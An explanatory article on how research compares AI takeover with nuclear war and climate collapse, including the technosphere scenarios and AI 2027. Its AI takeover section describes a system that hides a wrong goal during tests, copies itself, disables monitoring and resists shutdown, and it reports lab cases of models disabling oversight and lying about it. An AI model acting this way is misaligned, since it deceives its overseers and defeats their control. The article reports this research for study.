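# AI takeover in catastrophe scenarios, compared with climate collapse and war

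## What these studies do and which catastrophes they compare

Global catastrophic risk research studies events that could kill a large part of humanity or ruin living conditions across the world. It grew out of alarm over nuclear weapons after the Second World War and, later, over climate change. It became a field with its own vocabulary in the 2000s, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. The field is still small. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched a catalogue of scholarly work for the field's two main terms and found 3,437 documents, some of them false hits. Output rose from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

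Some of these studies include a scenario in which AI systems gain lasting control of functions a society depends on, such as government, the military, finance, energy, food and communications, and people cannot take it back. This outcome is usually called AI takeover. Researchers compare it with two older fears, nuclear war and climate collapse. The comparison is awkward because nobody has observed a takeover, while warheads can be counted and temperatures measured. Estimates of takeover therefore rest much more heavily on argument, and on the method each study uses to turn argument into a ranking or a number.

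### Scenarios, forecasts and horizon scans

A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future. Its makers choose assumptions and work out what follows, but need not say how likely the result is. Climate science has some of the most formal examples. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven emissions paths for the next round of climate modelling. In the High path, governments roll back current climate policies and emissions rise as far as the designers think plausible. Other exercises start from one situation and follow several branches from it, one of which may be an AI takeover.

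A forecast gives a probability or a quantity for a defined future event. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the coming century was about one in ten. Nobody will be able to score this forecast for a very long time.

A horizon scan is a structured search by experts for emerging or neglected issues, usually ending in a ranked list. Dal Prá and colleagues ran one in 2024 to find global catastrophic risks that researchers had underexplored. An issue can top such a list before anyone has worked out in detail how it would unfold.

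Some studies combine forecasts with scenarios. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that if countries keep the climate policies they had in 2025, warming has a one-in-four chance of passing 4 °C by 2150. The probability covers how the climate responds to the emissions, but nobody has estimated how likely countries are to keep those policies.

Van Vuuren and colleagues deliberately assign no probabilities to their scenarios. They note that existing probabilistic projections of emissions rest on methodological choices and subjective judgments that the research community does not widely share. They ask only that each path be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is more than negligible. Another reason to omit probabilities is that emissions depend on decisions by the same governments that read the scenarios, so publishing a path's probability could change how likely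 it is. A detailed story is also less probable than a vague one, because every added detail has to come true. A realistic probability for a single storyline would therefore be tiny, and many readers would take it as a reason to ignore the exercise.

Despite this refusal, the designers do make some coarse probability judgments. They judged that SSP5-8.5, the highest emissions path of the previous generation, had become implausible, citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. They also expect their own outermost paths to seem less likely than the ones in between. Readers supply their own odds when a scenario comes without them, which is presumably why the designers warn against treating their Medium path as the most likely.

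### AI takeover

AI systems could seize control, or people could hand it to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both under "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear path to regaining it.

The more familiar idea of AI takeover is that a system seizes control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence on general-purpose AI, lists three things a system would need in order to do so: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity.

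People new to the subject tend to find the propensity to escape control hardest to believe. Someone could instruct a system to escape, but the more common worry is a mistake in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place. This is harmless in a game, but a system that can make long plans and has learned a wrong goal in this way could have a reason to resist correction, since correction would stop it from reaching that goal.

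An AI system's opportunity to seize control depends on the access people give it. A customer service chatbot has little opportunity, but a system with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources or copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In a typical takeover scenario, developers train a system whose goal differs from the one they intended. The system detects when it is being tested and behaves well during tests. Companies or ministries, under pressure from competitors, connect it to money, servers or machinery. It then copies itself, gathers resources and disables the monitoring. When its operators eventually try to shut it down, they fail.

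Researchers have seen parts of this in laboratories. When told to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes these results as early evidence about component capabilities, but not evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. It also describes a less dramatic route, in which people deliberately release highly autonomous agents. Some agents already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own operating costs.

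*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control to AI without any rebellion by the AI. Its starting point is that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so firms need people as both workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this dependence fades. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies that earn those profits can spend them on shaping policy and public opinion. Managers and officials who insist on keeping people in charge fall behind rivals who don't.

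In another gradual scenario, by Kasirzadeh (2025), AI wears down political and economic systems until they lose their resilience and a collapse becomes more likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines it in a critique of this family of scenarios.

A handover differs from ordinary reliance on machines in that people cannot undo it. A city that lets software run its traffic lights, but could go back to the old system next month at some expense, has lost nothing permanent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures on each part of society spread to the others, so that people who try to use the state to protect their economic position find it already tending to act against their interests. The argument depends on this step, which is hard to test beforehand because deep dependence and irreversible loss of control can look alike until somebody makes a serious attempt to reverse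 course.

Some studies don't count a handover as loss of control in the full sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions it as "passive" loss of control but analyzes only the active form. A study that uses that analysis will therefore describe a narrower danger than one that starts from *Gradual Disempowerment*, even if both call it "loss of control".

### Nuclear war

A nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people through blast, fire and radiation, but the largest death tolls in the literature come from hunger. Burning cities, oilfields and industrial sites would send soot into the upper atmosphere, above the level where rain forms and could quickly wash it out. The soot would spread and dim sunlight for years, cooling the ground and shortening growing seasons. Harvests would then fail in many regions at once, including countries far from any missile strike, and famine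 would follow as stocks ran down and countries with spare grain stopped selling it.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. The cooling, crop losses and famine all depend on how much soot from burning cities rises into the atmosphere and stays there, which is disputed. Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019) modelled the fires and found that they would produce and spread less soot, with milder effects on the climate. This disagreement can change the estimated death toll by a very large number.

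Kristensen and Korda counted about 12,500 nuclear warheads in 2023, nearly nine-tenths of them Russian or American, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. The nuclear branch of a scenario has an advantage over the AI branch because its starting conditions already exist and every link in it is a physical process that other research teams can model independently.

### Climate collapse

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more above preindustrial levels by 2100. The world could warm that much if emissions are high, or if emissions are moderate and the climate is more sensitive to them than expected. The best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, but the paper cites an 18% chance that the true figure is above 4.5 °C.

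Tipping points, thresholds past which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, could push warming further. Thawing permafrost releases methane and carbon dioxide, which cause more warming and more thaw. Modelling of Antarctica suggests that at around 2 °C of warming, the West Antarctic ice sheet begins to lose ice that it would not regain if temperatures returned to today's levels. Crossing one threshold can also make crossing another more likely, which climate scientists call a tipping cascade. More speculatively, simulations suggest that very high carbon dioxide levels could break up the low cloud decks over the oceans and add about 8 °C of warming.

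Warming could kill a quarter of humanity only indirectly, by disrupting food supplies and politics. In the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. Kemp and colleagues project that, on a medium-high emissions path, some 2 billion people would live in places with a mean annual temperature above 29 °C by about 2070, compared with 30 million now, and that many of these places are in states that are already fragile. Failed harvests raise prices, governments ban food exports, weak states break down, and conflict or disease spreads across borders. Warming could also leave societies less able to recover from another disaster, such as nuclear war.

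They complain mainly that hardly anyone studies this chain. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health in one review, only 189 had a dedicated discussion of the more extreme effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had published fourteen special reports, none of which dealt with catastrophic change.

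Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (October 2022) that the worst cases already got plenty of attention. The two most extreme emissions paths, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, accounted for roughly half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts, although many researchers no longer thought them plausible. For a more realistic high path, with 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming, they cited projected damage of about 2% to 15% of world output in 2100, when most people would still be richer than today. They also worried that fear can be used to justify harmful policies, and pointed to the forced sterilisations and abortions that followed the overpopulation scare of the 1960s and 1970s.

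Kemp and colleagues replied that counting mentions of an emissions path is a poor measure of research on catastrophe. They seem to be right, since an emissions path does not include famines or wars. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, because researchers can overuse extreme emissions paths and still neglect what moderate emissions might do to a fragile society. In a separate exchange, Kelman pointed to decades of earlier disaster research, and Kemp and colleagues agreed that there was a rich history to build on.

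The critics' view of emissions is now largely accepted. The High path in the new set leads to about 3.3 °C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.7 °C for SSP5-8.5 in the same simple climate model. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7 °C of the gap between SSP5-8.5 and today's policies to real progress in cutting emissions, and the rest to the old path never having been very likely. The estimate of 2 billion people in extreme heat needs redoing, because the medium-high path it uses is also above the whole new set, at least until 2100. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projects 2.8 °C of warming over the century under current policies.

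The range around the High path runs from 2.6 to 4.4 °C, and the World Climate Research Programme's (WCRP) *cmip7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100. Modellers will now run every path to at least 2150, which partly answers another complaint in the reply to Burgess, that stopping at 2100 hides the worst. But the new paths do little to answer the question about food and failing states. Van Vuuren and colleagues assume in every path that climate change does no damage to the societies producing the emissions, and leave other models to work out the damage afterwards. The scenarios themselves therefore cannot include a society broken by warming. Van Vuuren and colleagues admit that the assumption matters most for the high paths.

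### What counts as a catastrophe

Studies define global catastrophe differently. Kemp and colleagues reserve "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They call a 10% loss "global decimation" and concede that both numbers are partly arbitrary. Jehn and colleagues report a looser common usage, which includes any significant global loss of well-being, even if few people die.

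Extinction means the death of every human being, though some studies also count a catastrophe that leaves only a few thousand survivors. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Writers in the field give examples such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a long-lasting world dictatorship. Kemp and colleagues avoid the term, which they find "deeply ambiguous" because it depends on first agreeing what humanity's prospects ought to be.

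Kulveit and colleagues describe an AI outcome called "relative disempowerment", in which people stay alive and even prosper on income from capital or the state, while AI systems make a growing share of important decisions. If this continued until people permanently lost the ability to direct their own future, it would be an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, even if nobody died from it.

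| Outcome | Global catastrophe (a quarter of humanity dead, critical systems disrupted) | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear famine kills 5 billion people and the survivors rebuild | Yes | No | No |
| People live in comfort but have permanently lost control to AI systems | No | No | Yes |
| Every human being dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle row is debatable, because someone who finds a comfortable life under competent machines acceptable will not call it a catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself concedes that such an outcome in culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself".

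### How the studies weigh one threat against another

Many scenario exercises, including the seven climate paths, describe possible futures without estimating how likely each one is. Readers have to judge for themselves how much to worry about each.

Horizon scans and government surveys usually rank or score threats, often using experts' ratings of how likely each one is and how damaging it would be. The results don't show how much the threats differ, so the third and fourth on a list may be nearly equal or a thousand times apart.

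Forecasters give probabilities, sometimes as a hazard rate, the chance per year that a damaging event occurs. A probability doesn't measure how much harm the event would do, so some studies multiply the probability by the harm to get an expected burden. They may measure harm in deaths or in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

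Ranking threats by probability can give a different order from ranking them by expected deaths. Suppose one threat has a 1% chance each year of killing a million people, and another has a 0.01% chance each year of killing a billion. The first is a hundred times more likely, but the second has more expected deaths, 100,000 a year compared with 10,000.

The estimated burden of an AI takeover is unusually sensitive to these issues. A seizure of power that killed everyone would dominate almost any table of expected burdens, even at a low probability. A handover that left people healthy and comfortable but with no say in how the world is run would add nothing to the table, because DALYs measure only health.

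## Ten scenarios for Earth in a thousand years

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) describes ten possible states of human civilisation a thousand years from now. In one of them, AI has spread across the solar system while people live comfortably on Earth. The paper's purpose is to help astronomers search for technosignatures, not to study AI risk. Technosignatures are signs of technology visible from a great distance, such as industrial gases in a planet's atmosphere or city lights on its night side.

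Earth is the only known planet with technology, so researchers usually imagine alien civilisations by extending human trends. In the classic example, from 1964, the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev assumed that energy use would keep growing by 1% a year and calculated that humanity would need the sun's entire output in 3,200 years. Haqq-Misra and colleagues thought this too narrow, since a civilisation might also level off or collapse. To cover a wider range of futures, they borrowed a method from futures studies, which governments and companies use for long-range planning.

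### From 5,760 combinations to ten

In general morphological analysis, researchers break a question into a few independent factors, list the values each factor could take, and discard contradictory combinations of those values. Haqq-Misra and colleagues took their factors from a standard planning checklist that covers politics, economics, society and technology.

They kept the options for the first three coarse, because today's ideologies may not last a thousand years. The economy has either scarcity or plenty. Political power belongs to one actor, a few, everybody or nobody. Society is either hierarchical or distributed, where "distributed" means that people mostly deal with one another as equals. That makes 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations.

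Technology has five factors of its own:

- how far technology overlaps with the living world (five options);
- whether most of it sits around one place in space, two, several or none in particular (four);
- whether it evolves by itself or somebody plans it (two);
- how far it acts without people (three);
- the size of its smallest connected parts (three).

These make 360 combinations, and 16 × 360 = 5,760 altogether.

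The 5,760 possible worlds were too many to examine one by one, so the study scored pairs of values instead, from 0 for no consistency to 3 for high consistency. There are only 20 pairs among the political, economic and social values, and 113 among the technological ones. Rejecting a pair removes every world that contains it. For example, the study treats rule by one actor as inconsistent with a distributed society, which alone eliminates 720 worlds.

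On the political side, they kept pairs that scored 2 or 3. Twelve of the 20 pairs passed, and only three complete combinations contained no rejected pair. Two are hierarchical worlds of scarcity, one with a single ruler and the other with a few rulers. The one with a few rulers is the closest to the present. The third combination has plenty, shared power and a distributed society. None of the three has rule by nobody. On the technological side, they kept only pairs that scored 3, which left 63 of the 113 pairs and 11 combinations.

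Three societies and 11 technologies make 33 possible worlds. For each world, the authors asked whether the society and the technology suited each other at the level of the "myth" that guides the civilisation, such as "survival of the fittest" for the world with a few rulers. Sixteen worlds passed, and grouping those that differed only in technical detail left ten scenarios.

The method is less mechanical than all this counting suggests. The authors removed about half of the 33 candidates by asking whether two myths suit each other, which is largely a matter of taste. They admit that filling in each world took some creativity, and that another team could start from the same inputs and describe different worlds.

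The authors used Claude, Anthropic's language model, at most stages. Claude first assessed each pair, giving short arguments for and against its consistency, and the authors corrected the assessments. They report that this saved a lot of time and produced some errors. Claude also put the surviving combinations into ordinary prose and drafted a description of 300 to 500 words for each of the final ten. The authors made the decisions, chose the myths and set the populations. Still, a first draft can influence the people who correct it, and the authors report no comparison with a run done without Claude.

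They used the descriptions to work out how people in each world meet their basic needs, at minimum food and protection, then how much land those people farm or build on, and finally what an astronomer could see from afar. The table gives their estimates of carbon dioxide in Earth's air, in parts per million (ppm). Today's level is about 420 ppm, and before agriculture it was about 280 ppm.

| Scenario | Economy and political power | The world after a thousand years | CO₂ (ppm) |
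|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Big Brother is Watching | Scarcity, one ruler | An autocrat rations resources on a heavily monitored, urban Earth | 11,000 |
| S2 Wild West | Scarcity, a few rulers | Competition for dwindling resources intensifies and climate change adds to unrest | 3,200 |
| S3 Golden Age | Plenty, shared power | Vital resources are abundant and technology stays in the service of people | 750 |
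| S4 Living with the Land | Scarcity, a few rulers | People live by subsistence with simple tools | 290 |
| S5 Transhumanism | Plenty, shared power | People redesign the biosphere and make Mars habitable | 280 |
| S6 Sword of Damocles | Scarcity, a few rulers | Everyone depends on a fragile, engineered life-support system | 30,000 |
| S7 Restoration | Plenty, shared power | After a collapse, people repair the biosphere with simple technology | 350 |
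| S8 Ouroboros | Scarcity, a few rulers | Oligarchs rule after an AI catastrophe, and growth alternates with collapse | 1,400 |
| S9 Deus Ex Machina | Plenty, shared power | Sentient AI leaves Earth and spreads through the solar system | 280 |
| S10 Out of Eden | Plenty, shared power | Opponents of technology keep Earth pristine while its supporters live in space | 280 |

### Where AI comes in

The analysis covers AI control under the factor that describes how far technology acts without people. At the lowest level, technology helps people deal with the natural world. At today's level, it also gives them access to a world of symbols they couldn't otherwise reach. At the highest level, completely autonomous agents act in both worlds.

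Technology with no human in the loop remains in only four of the 11 technological combinations. In all four, somebody designed the technology, and it shares nothing with the living world. The study pairs these four only with societies that have plenty and shared power. Fully autonomous technology is therefore an option only in S9 and S10, and never in a world of scarcity, hierarchy or concentrated power. This is nearly the reverse of the usual takeover story, in which competition drives people to hand control to AI. Part of the reason may be that the scoring rule was stricter for technology than for politics, where a moderate fit was enough.

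In S9, a nonbiological civilisation of sentient AI emerges, leaves Earth, builds megastructures across the solar system and rebuilds the entire surfaces of Mars and Venus. The total population reaches 200 trillion, presumably almost all of it machines. S9 is the only scenario in which growth comes close to Kardashev's 1% a year, and AI, not people, drives that growth. Humans stay on Earth, where a handful of technological "gifts" from the departed AI give them an economy of plenty.

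Whether this is a takeover depends on whether people can repair or replace the gifts. If they can't, their way of life depends on machines they do not control, even though the makers have gone. Humanity has also lost the rest of the solar system, perhaps for good, which some writers would count as an existential catastrophe. AI holds almost all the power in the solar system, yet S9 is formally labelled "rule by all", or democracy, because the political factor has no separate option for rule by machines.

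S10 is milder. People quarrel over technology and separate, and autonomous systems in space help make scientific breakthroughs. Nothing in the summary suggests that anyone has lost control of these systems. Two of the four technological combinations grouped under S10 don't include full autonomy.

S8 is the only scenario with an AI disaster. Human oligarchs gain power after "an AI catastrophe" and extract what they can from Earth, hoping to transcend it before the next collapse. They build bunkers underground and on the moon, while specialised tools improve but knowledge of whole systems decays. The paper's summary, which also appears on the scenarios' public website, Project Janus, describes the catastrophe only in those three words. It is therefore unclear whether an AI system seized something, broke down or was used in an attack.

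The AI catastrophe in S8 also can't have come from the analysis of combinations, because S8's technology is at the lowest level, where tools only help people deal with nature. The authors and Claude must have added it later, when they were writing a history for each world. In other scenarios AI is ordinary machinery that runs asteroid mines (S2, S3, S6 and S9) and clears debris from orbit (S6).

### Climate and scarcity

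Climate change has no factor of its own either. Haqq-Misra and colleagues treat the environment as a result of the political, economic, social and technological choices. They estimated each world's industrial pollution from its population and built-up land, then scaled what human activity has added to the air so far in proportion. Human activity has added 140 ppm of carbon dioxide, and S1 has 79 times today's industrial pollution, so its level is 280 + 79 × 140, or about 11,000 ppm.

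In S1, 30 billion people live with deepening scarcity, most of them under surveillance in a vast city, while large numbers of the elite have moved to space settlements. S2 has 100 billion people, and its summary is the only one that mentions climate change by name, as a cause of inequality and unrest. S7 comes closest to a story of ecological collapse. After a catastrophe and the loss of their advanced technology, some 4 billion people make most things locally and try to heal the damage. The summary doesn't give the cause of the catastrophe, and the survivors' world is one of the more pleasant ones.

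The researchers scaled the gases directly and left proper climate modelling for later, so the scenarios don't project temperatures or harvest failures. For S1, S2 and S6, they had to assume that people also reflect sunlight away from Earth, because otherwise the carbon dioxide could set off a runaway greenhouse effect.

Scarcity plays a larger role than climate, since it is one of only two economic options and defines half the scenarios. None of the ten summaries mentions a war. The set is therefore a lopsided comparison of catastrophes, which is not a fault in a study about telescopes but limits what readers can learn from it about AI.

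### What the method rules out

Every scenario rests on five shared assumptions. The first is that humans have not gone extinct, which excludes any AI takeover, nuclear war or change in climate that kills everyone before scoring begins. The authors exclude extinction because their method derives technology from human needs. They concede that the relics of dead civilisations could be the most prominent technosignatures in the galaxy, but leave them to a later study. They also exclude worlds at a turning point, so a takeover still in progress would not qualify.

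Excluding human extinction probably limits the AI branch more than the others, because extinction is central to many arguments about AI takeover, whereas some people survive in the usual accounts of nuclear famine and extreme warming. An AI civilisation that had killed humanity might look much like S9 through a telescope, but the set could include only the version with living humans.

The authors assign no probabilities to the scenarios and warn readers against inferring any from how many scenarios share an outcome. Nine of the ten worlds leak radio signals, but it doesn't follow that 90% of civilisations would. By the same reasoning, the one AI catastrophe among the ten doesn't imply a 10% chance of such a catastrophe.

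### A simulation of collapse and recovery

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, April 2026) simulated how often each civilisation would collapse over the thousand years and how much of that time it would remain active. Two of the three researchers who created the scenarios worked on it with a new colleague.

Each civilisation in the model has a level of technology, T, which starts at 1, and a stock of resources, R, which starts at R₀. In every active year, technology grows by a fixed amount r and the civilisation uses up a fixed amount of resources δ:

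T(t+1) = T(t) + r

R(t+1) = R(t) − δ

It collapses when the stock reaches zero. It also collapses if a random event strikes, at a hazard rate of h. In a collapse it keeps only a share c of its technology and loses all its resources:

T(t+1) = c × T(t)

R(t+1) = 0

Nothing then changes for d years. After this dormant period, the civilisation recovers a fraction f of its original stock (R = f × R₀) and starts growing again.

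Each scenario was run 200 times. Most inputs varied between runs, by around 5% for the resource stock and around ten years for the recovery delay, but the growth rate and the hazard rate stayed fixed. The main measure is the duty cycle, the share of years in which a civilisation has any resources left. A civilisation with a duty cycle of 38% would be active for only about 380 years in a thousand, which might help explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations.

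The inputs come from the stories. The paper assumes, for instance, that a single ruler can organise a quick recovery while a few rival rulers take longer, and it states that such values "are not based on empirical observation". The table shows the paper's inputs beside its results and adds a column that divides the starting stock by yearly use.

| Scenario | Starting stock | Yearly use | Years until empty | Recovery delay (years) | Fraction recovered | Hazard rate | Reported result |
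|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 400 | 1.2 | 333 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.003 | Nearly 10 collapses |
| S2 | 700 | 1.5 | 467 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.001 | Collapse in every run |
| S3 | 2,400 | 0 | Never | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | No collapse |
| S4 | 600 | 2.5 | 240 | 100 | 0.10 | 0 | 6.6 collapses, active 38% of the time |
| S5 | 2,500 | 0.1 | 25,000 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.0005 | No collapse in about two-thirds of runs |
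| S6 | 1,600 | 1.0 | 1,600 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 4.5 collapses |
| S7 | 400 | 1.5 | 267 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 7.5 collapses, active 57% |
| S8 | 800 | 1.3 | 615 | 70 | 0.35 | 0 | 2 collapses, active 87% |
| S9 | 900 | 1.3 | 692 | 70 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.5 collapses, active 91% |
| S10 | 2,700 | 0 | Never | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | No collapse |

The model's results for S9, the AI scenario, can be checked by hand. S9 starts with 900 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year. Its hazard rate is zero, so it collapses only when its resources run out, after about 692 years (900 / 1.3). The mean over the 200 runs was about 689 years, a difference small enough to attribute to random variation in the inputs. After 70 dormant years, S9 recovers 35% of its initial stock, or 315 units, which last another 242 years. The second collapse would then come around year 1,004, just after the simulation ends. Small variations make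 it happen before the end in about half of the runs, which explains the reported average of 1.5 collapses.

S6, by contrast, has enough resources for 1,600 years, so only a random event can cause its first collapse. At an annual hazard rate of 0.005, the chance of at least one such event is about 39% over a century (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) and above 99% over the full thousand years.

S3 and S10 cannot collapse in any run because their inputs set both resource depletion and hazards to zero.

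The oddest case is S4, where people live by subsistence and discourage technology. The earlier study counted it among the worlds that could last far beyond a thousand years, but Blanco and colleagues gave it the highest rate of resource use of all ten, two and a half times that of S6, where 200 billion people depend on engineered planets. S4's 600 units last 240 years. Each recovery restores only 60 units, enough for 24 years before another century of dormancy. The total is 384 active years in a thousand, shown as 38% in the table. A lower rate of use, which would surely fit the scenario better, could have made S4 one of the most durable civilisations in the set.

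Only the growth rate for S2 matches the earlier study, although the paper describes all the rates as taken directly from it. S9 originally grew by 0.98% a year, enough to multiply a quantity about 17,000 times over a millennium, but in the simulation its technology gains 0.0011 a year and would only about double. This mismatch can't affect the collapses, because the level of technology plays no part in causing them. For the same reason, the share of technology that survives a collapse can't affect the duty cycle. That share was dropped from the sensitivity tests after its effect was found to be "negligible".

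### What the hazard rate leaves out

AI risk should appear in the model's hazard rate, which the paper describes as a background level of outside threats, such as AI misalignment, interstellar conflict or catastrophic environmental feedbacks. A single number covers all of these, so the model can't show whether AI is more dangerous than the rest.

The hazard rate is zero in S8 and S9, the two scenarios with the most dramatic AI events. The paper justifies its zeros by social stability, low-impact lifestyles or resilient infrastructure. None of these clearly applies to S8, where oligarchs come to power after an AI catastrophe, and the paper's description of S9 includes "instability risk". The AI in S9 may pose no threat once it has left, but it has to emerge and leave within the same thousand years.

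Even with a higher hazard rate, the model would not represent a takeover, because every collapse in its equations ends in recovery after a fixed delay, whereas people cannot reverse a takeover. The model also counts a civilisation as active whenever it has resources, regardless of who controls them, so machines that had taken everything from humanity could have a duty cycle of 100%. The paper lists the emergence of post-biological intelligence among the effects it excludes, but still simulates S9 as a civilisation that expands too fast and runs out of resources.

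### Do depletion and recovery matter most?

The paper tests which inputs matter most by changing them one at a time in the seven scenarios that collapsed in every run. It reports that the rate of resource use and the fraction recovered after a collapse had the largest effects in all of them except S6, where the hazard rate dominated. It suggests that using fewer resources may be at least as important for avoiding collapse as reducing existential hazards. It adds that seed vaults and stores of practical knowledge would raise the fraction recovered, while AI safety research, pandemic preparedness and nuclear risk reduction would lower the hazard rate.

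Much of this follows from the model's design. An active civilisation only depletes its stock of resources, and nothing regrows. Any civilisation that uses more than a thousandth of its starting stock each year must therefore collapse before the simulation ends. This is an odd way to model S9, which starts with barely a third of S3's resources even though its AI captures a large fraction of the sun's energy. The paper acknowledges that the model ignores how new technology could enlarge the stock. In three of the seven scenarios, S4, S8 and S9, the hazard rate starts at zero, so depletion causes every collapse.

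The ranking also depends on the range tested for each input. Yearly resource use ranged from 0.1 to 2.5, and across that range the time S9 takes to empty its stock falls from 9,000 years to 360. The hazard rate ranged from zero to 0.005, the value already used in S6. A higher maximum rate would have made hazards look more important.

Even within these ranges, hazards seem to matter more in S9 than the reported ranking suggests. Under the published equations, raising the hazard rate from zero to 0.005 cuts the duty cycle of S9 from about 91% to roughly 70%. Raising the fraction recovered across its whole range, from 0.10 to 0.80, increases the duty cycle only from about 83% to 93%. The fraction recovered applies only after the first collapse, so it cannot affect when that collapse happens. According to the paper, a high fraction delays the first collapse in S8, but under its equations that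 collapse comes after about 615 years whatever the fraction, and a high fraction delays the second collapse instead.

A point about thresholds holds up better. In S8, the number of collapses falls from three to one as the fraction recovered rises from 0.15 to 0.60. A modest improvement can prevent an entire collapse near the boundary between two outcomes but achieves little elsewhere. This seems a reasonable argument for seed vaults, at least for a society that lives off a limited stock.

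The paper concludes that the long-term fate of a civilisation is "less a matter of luck than of design". This is true in its model partly because half of the scenarios assume a hazard rate of zero.

The later study also counts scenarios, which the earlier study warned against. It cites the fact that only S3 and S10 avoided collapse entirely as support for the view that most civilisations are fragile. But the ten scenarios were not chosen as a sample of civilisations. Press coverage went further. In April 2026, Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* said that some types of civilisation "appear to be doomed". Project Janus' *Press & Interviews* page lists an El País article from the following month with the headline "Stable utopias are the least likely scenarios", although neither study gives a probability for any of the ten.

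## AI 2027 and other scenarios built around AI

The ten scenarios for Earth in a thousand years include only one AI disaster, described in three words. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, covers the subject in a full narrative. It follows events from 2025 to 2030, mostly month by month, and explains at each step who gives AI systems more control and why. In one of its two endings, AI systems take over and kill nearly everyone. In the other, a small group of Americans keeps control of the most powerful systems.

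### How the authors wrote it

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that got many things wrong but foresaw American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He founded the AI Futures Project to produce a sequel, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

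AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until it reached an ending. Its writers then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the takeover ending first, and say they weren't trying to reach any particular outcome. Afterwards they wrote a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises.

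Lifland said in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted AI 2027 to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They accepted the drawbacks of detail because specific claims give readers something to dispute. The authors call their task impossible but still worth attempting, and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go.

### The forecasts behind the story

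AI that does AI research drives the plot of AI 2027. Better systems speed up the research, which produces better systems sooner. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which the scenario counts as the other half of progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September.

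| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the takeover ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human engineer in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the intellectual work of AI research, to the same standard | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level far above the best human | November 2027 |
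| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task, far better than the best human | December 2027 |

AI 2027 bases the first date mainly on measurements by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long the coding tasks it can handle take a skilled person. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 systems could reliably do tasks that take a person years.

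AI 2027 estimates each later date from the time human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, shortened to allow for AI's help. A step that would take people five years takes three months at a multiplier of 20.

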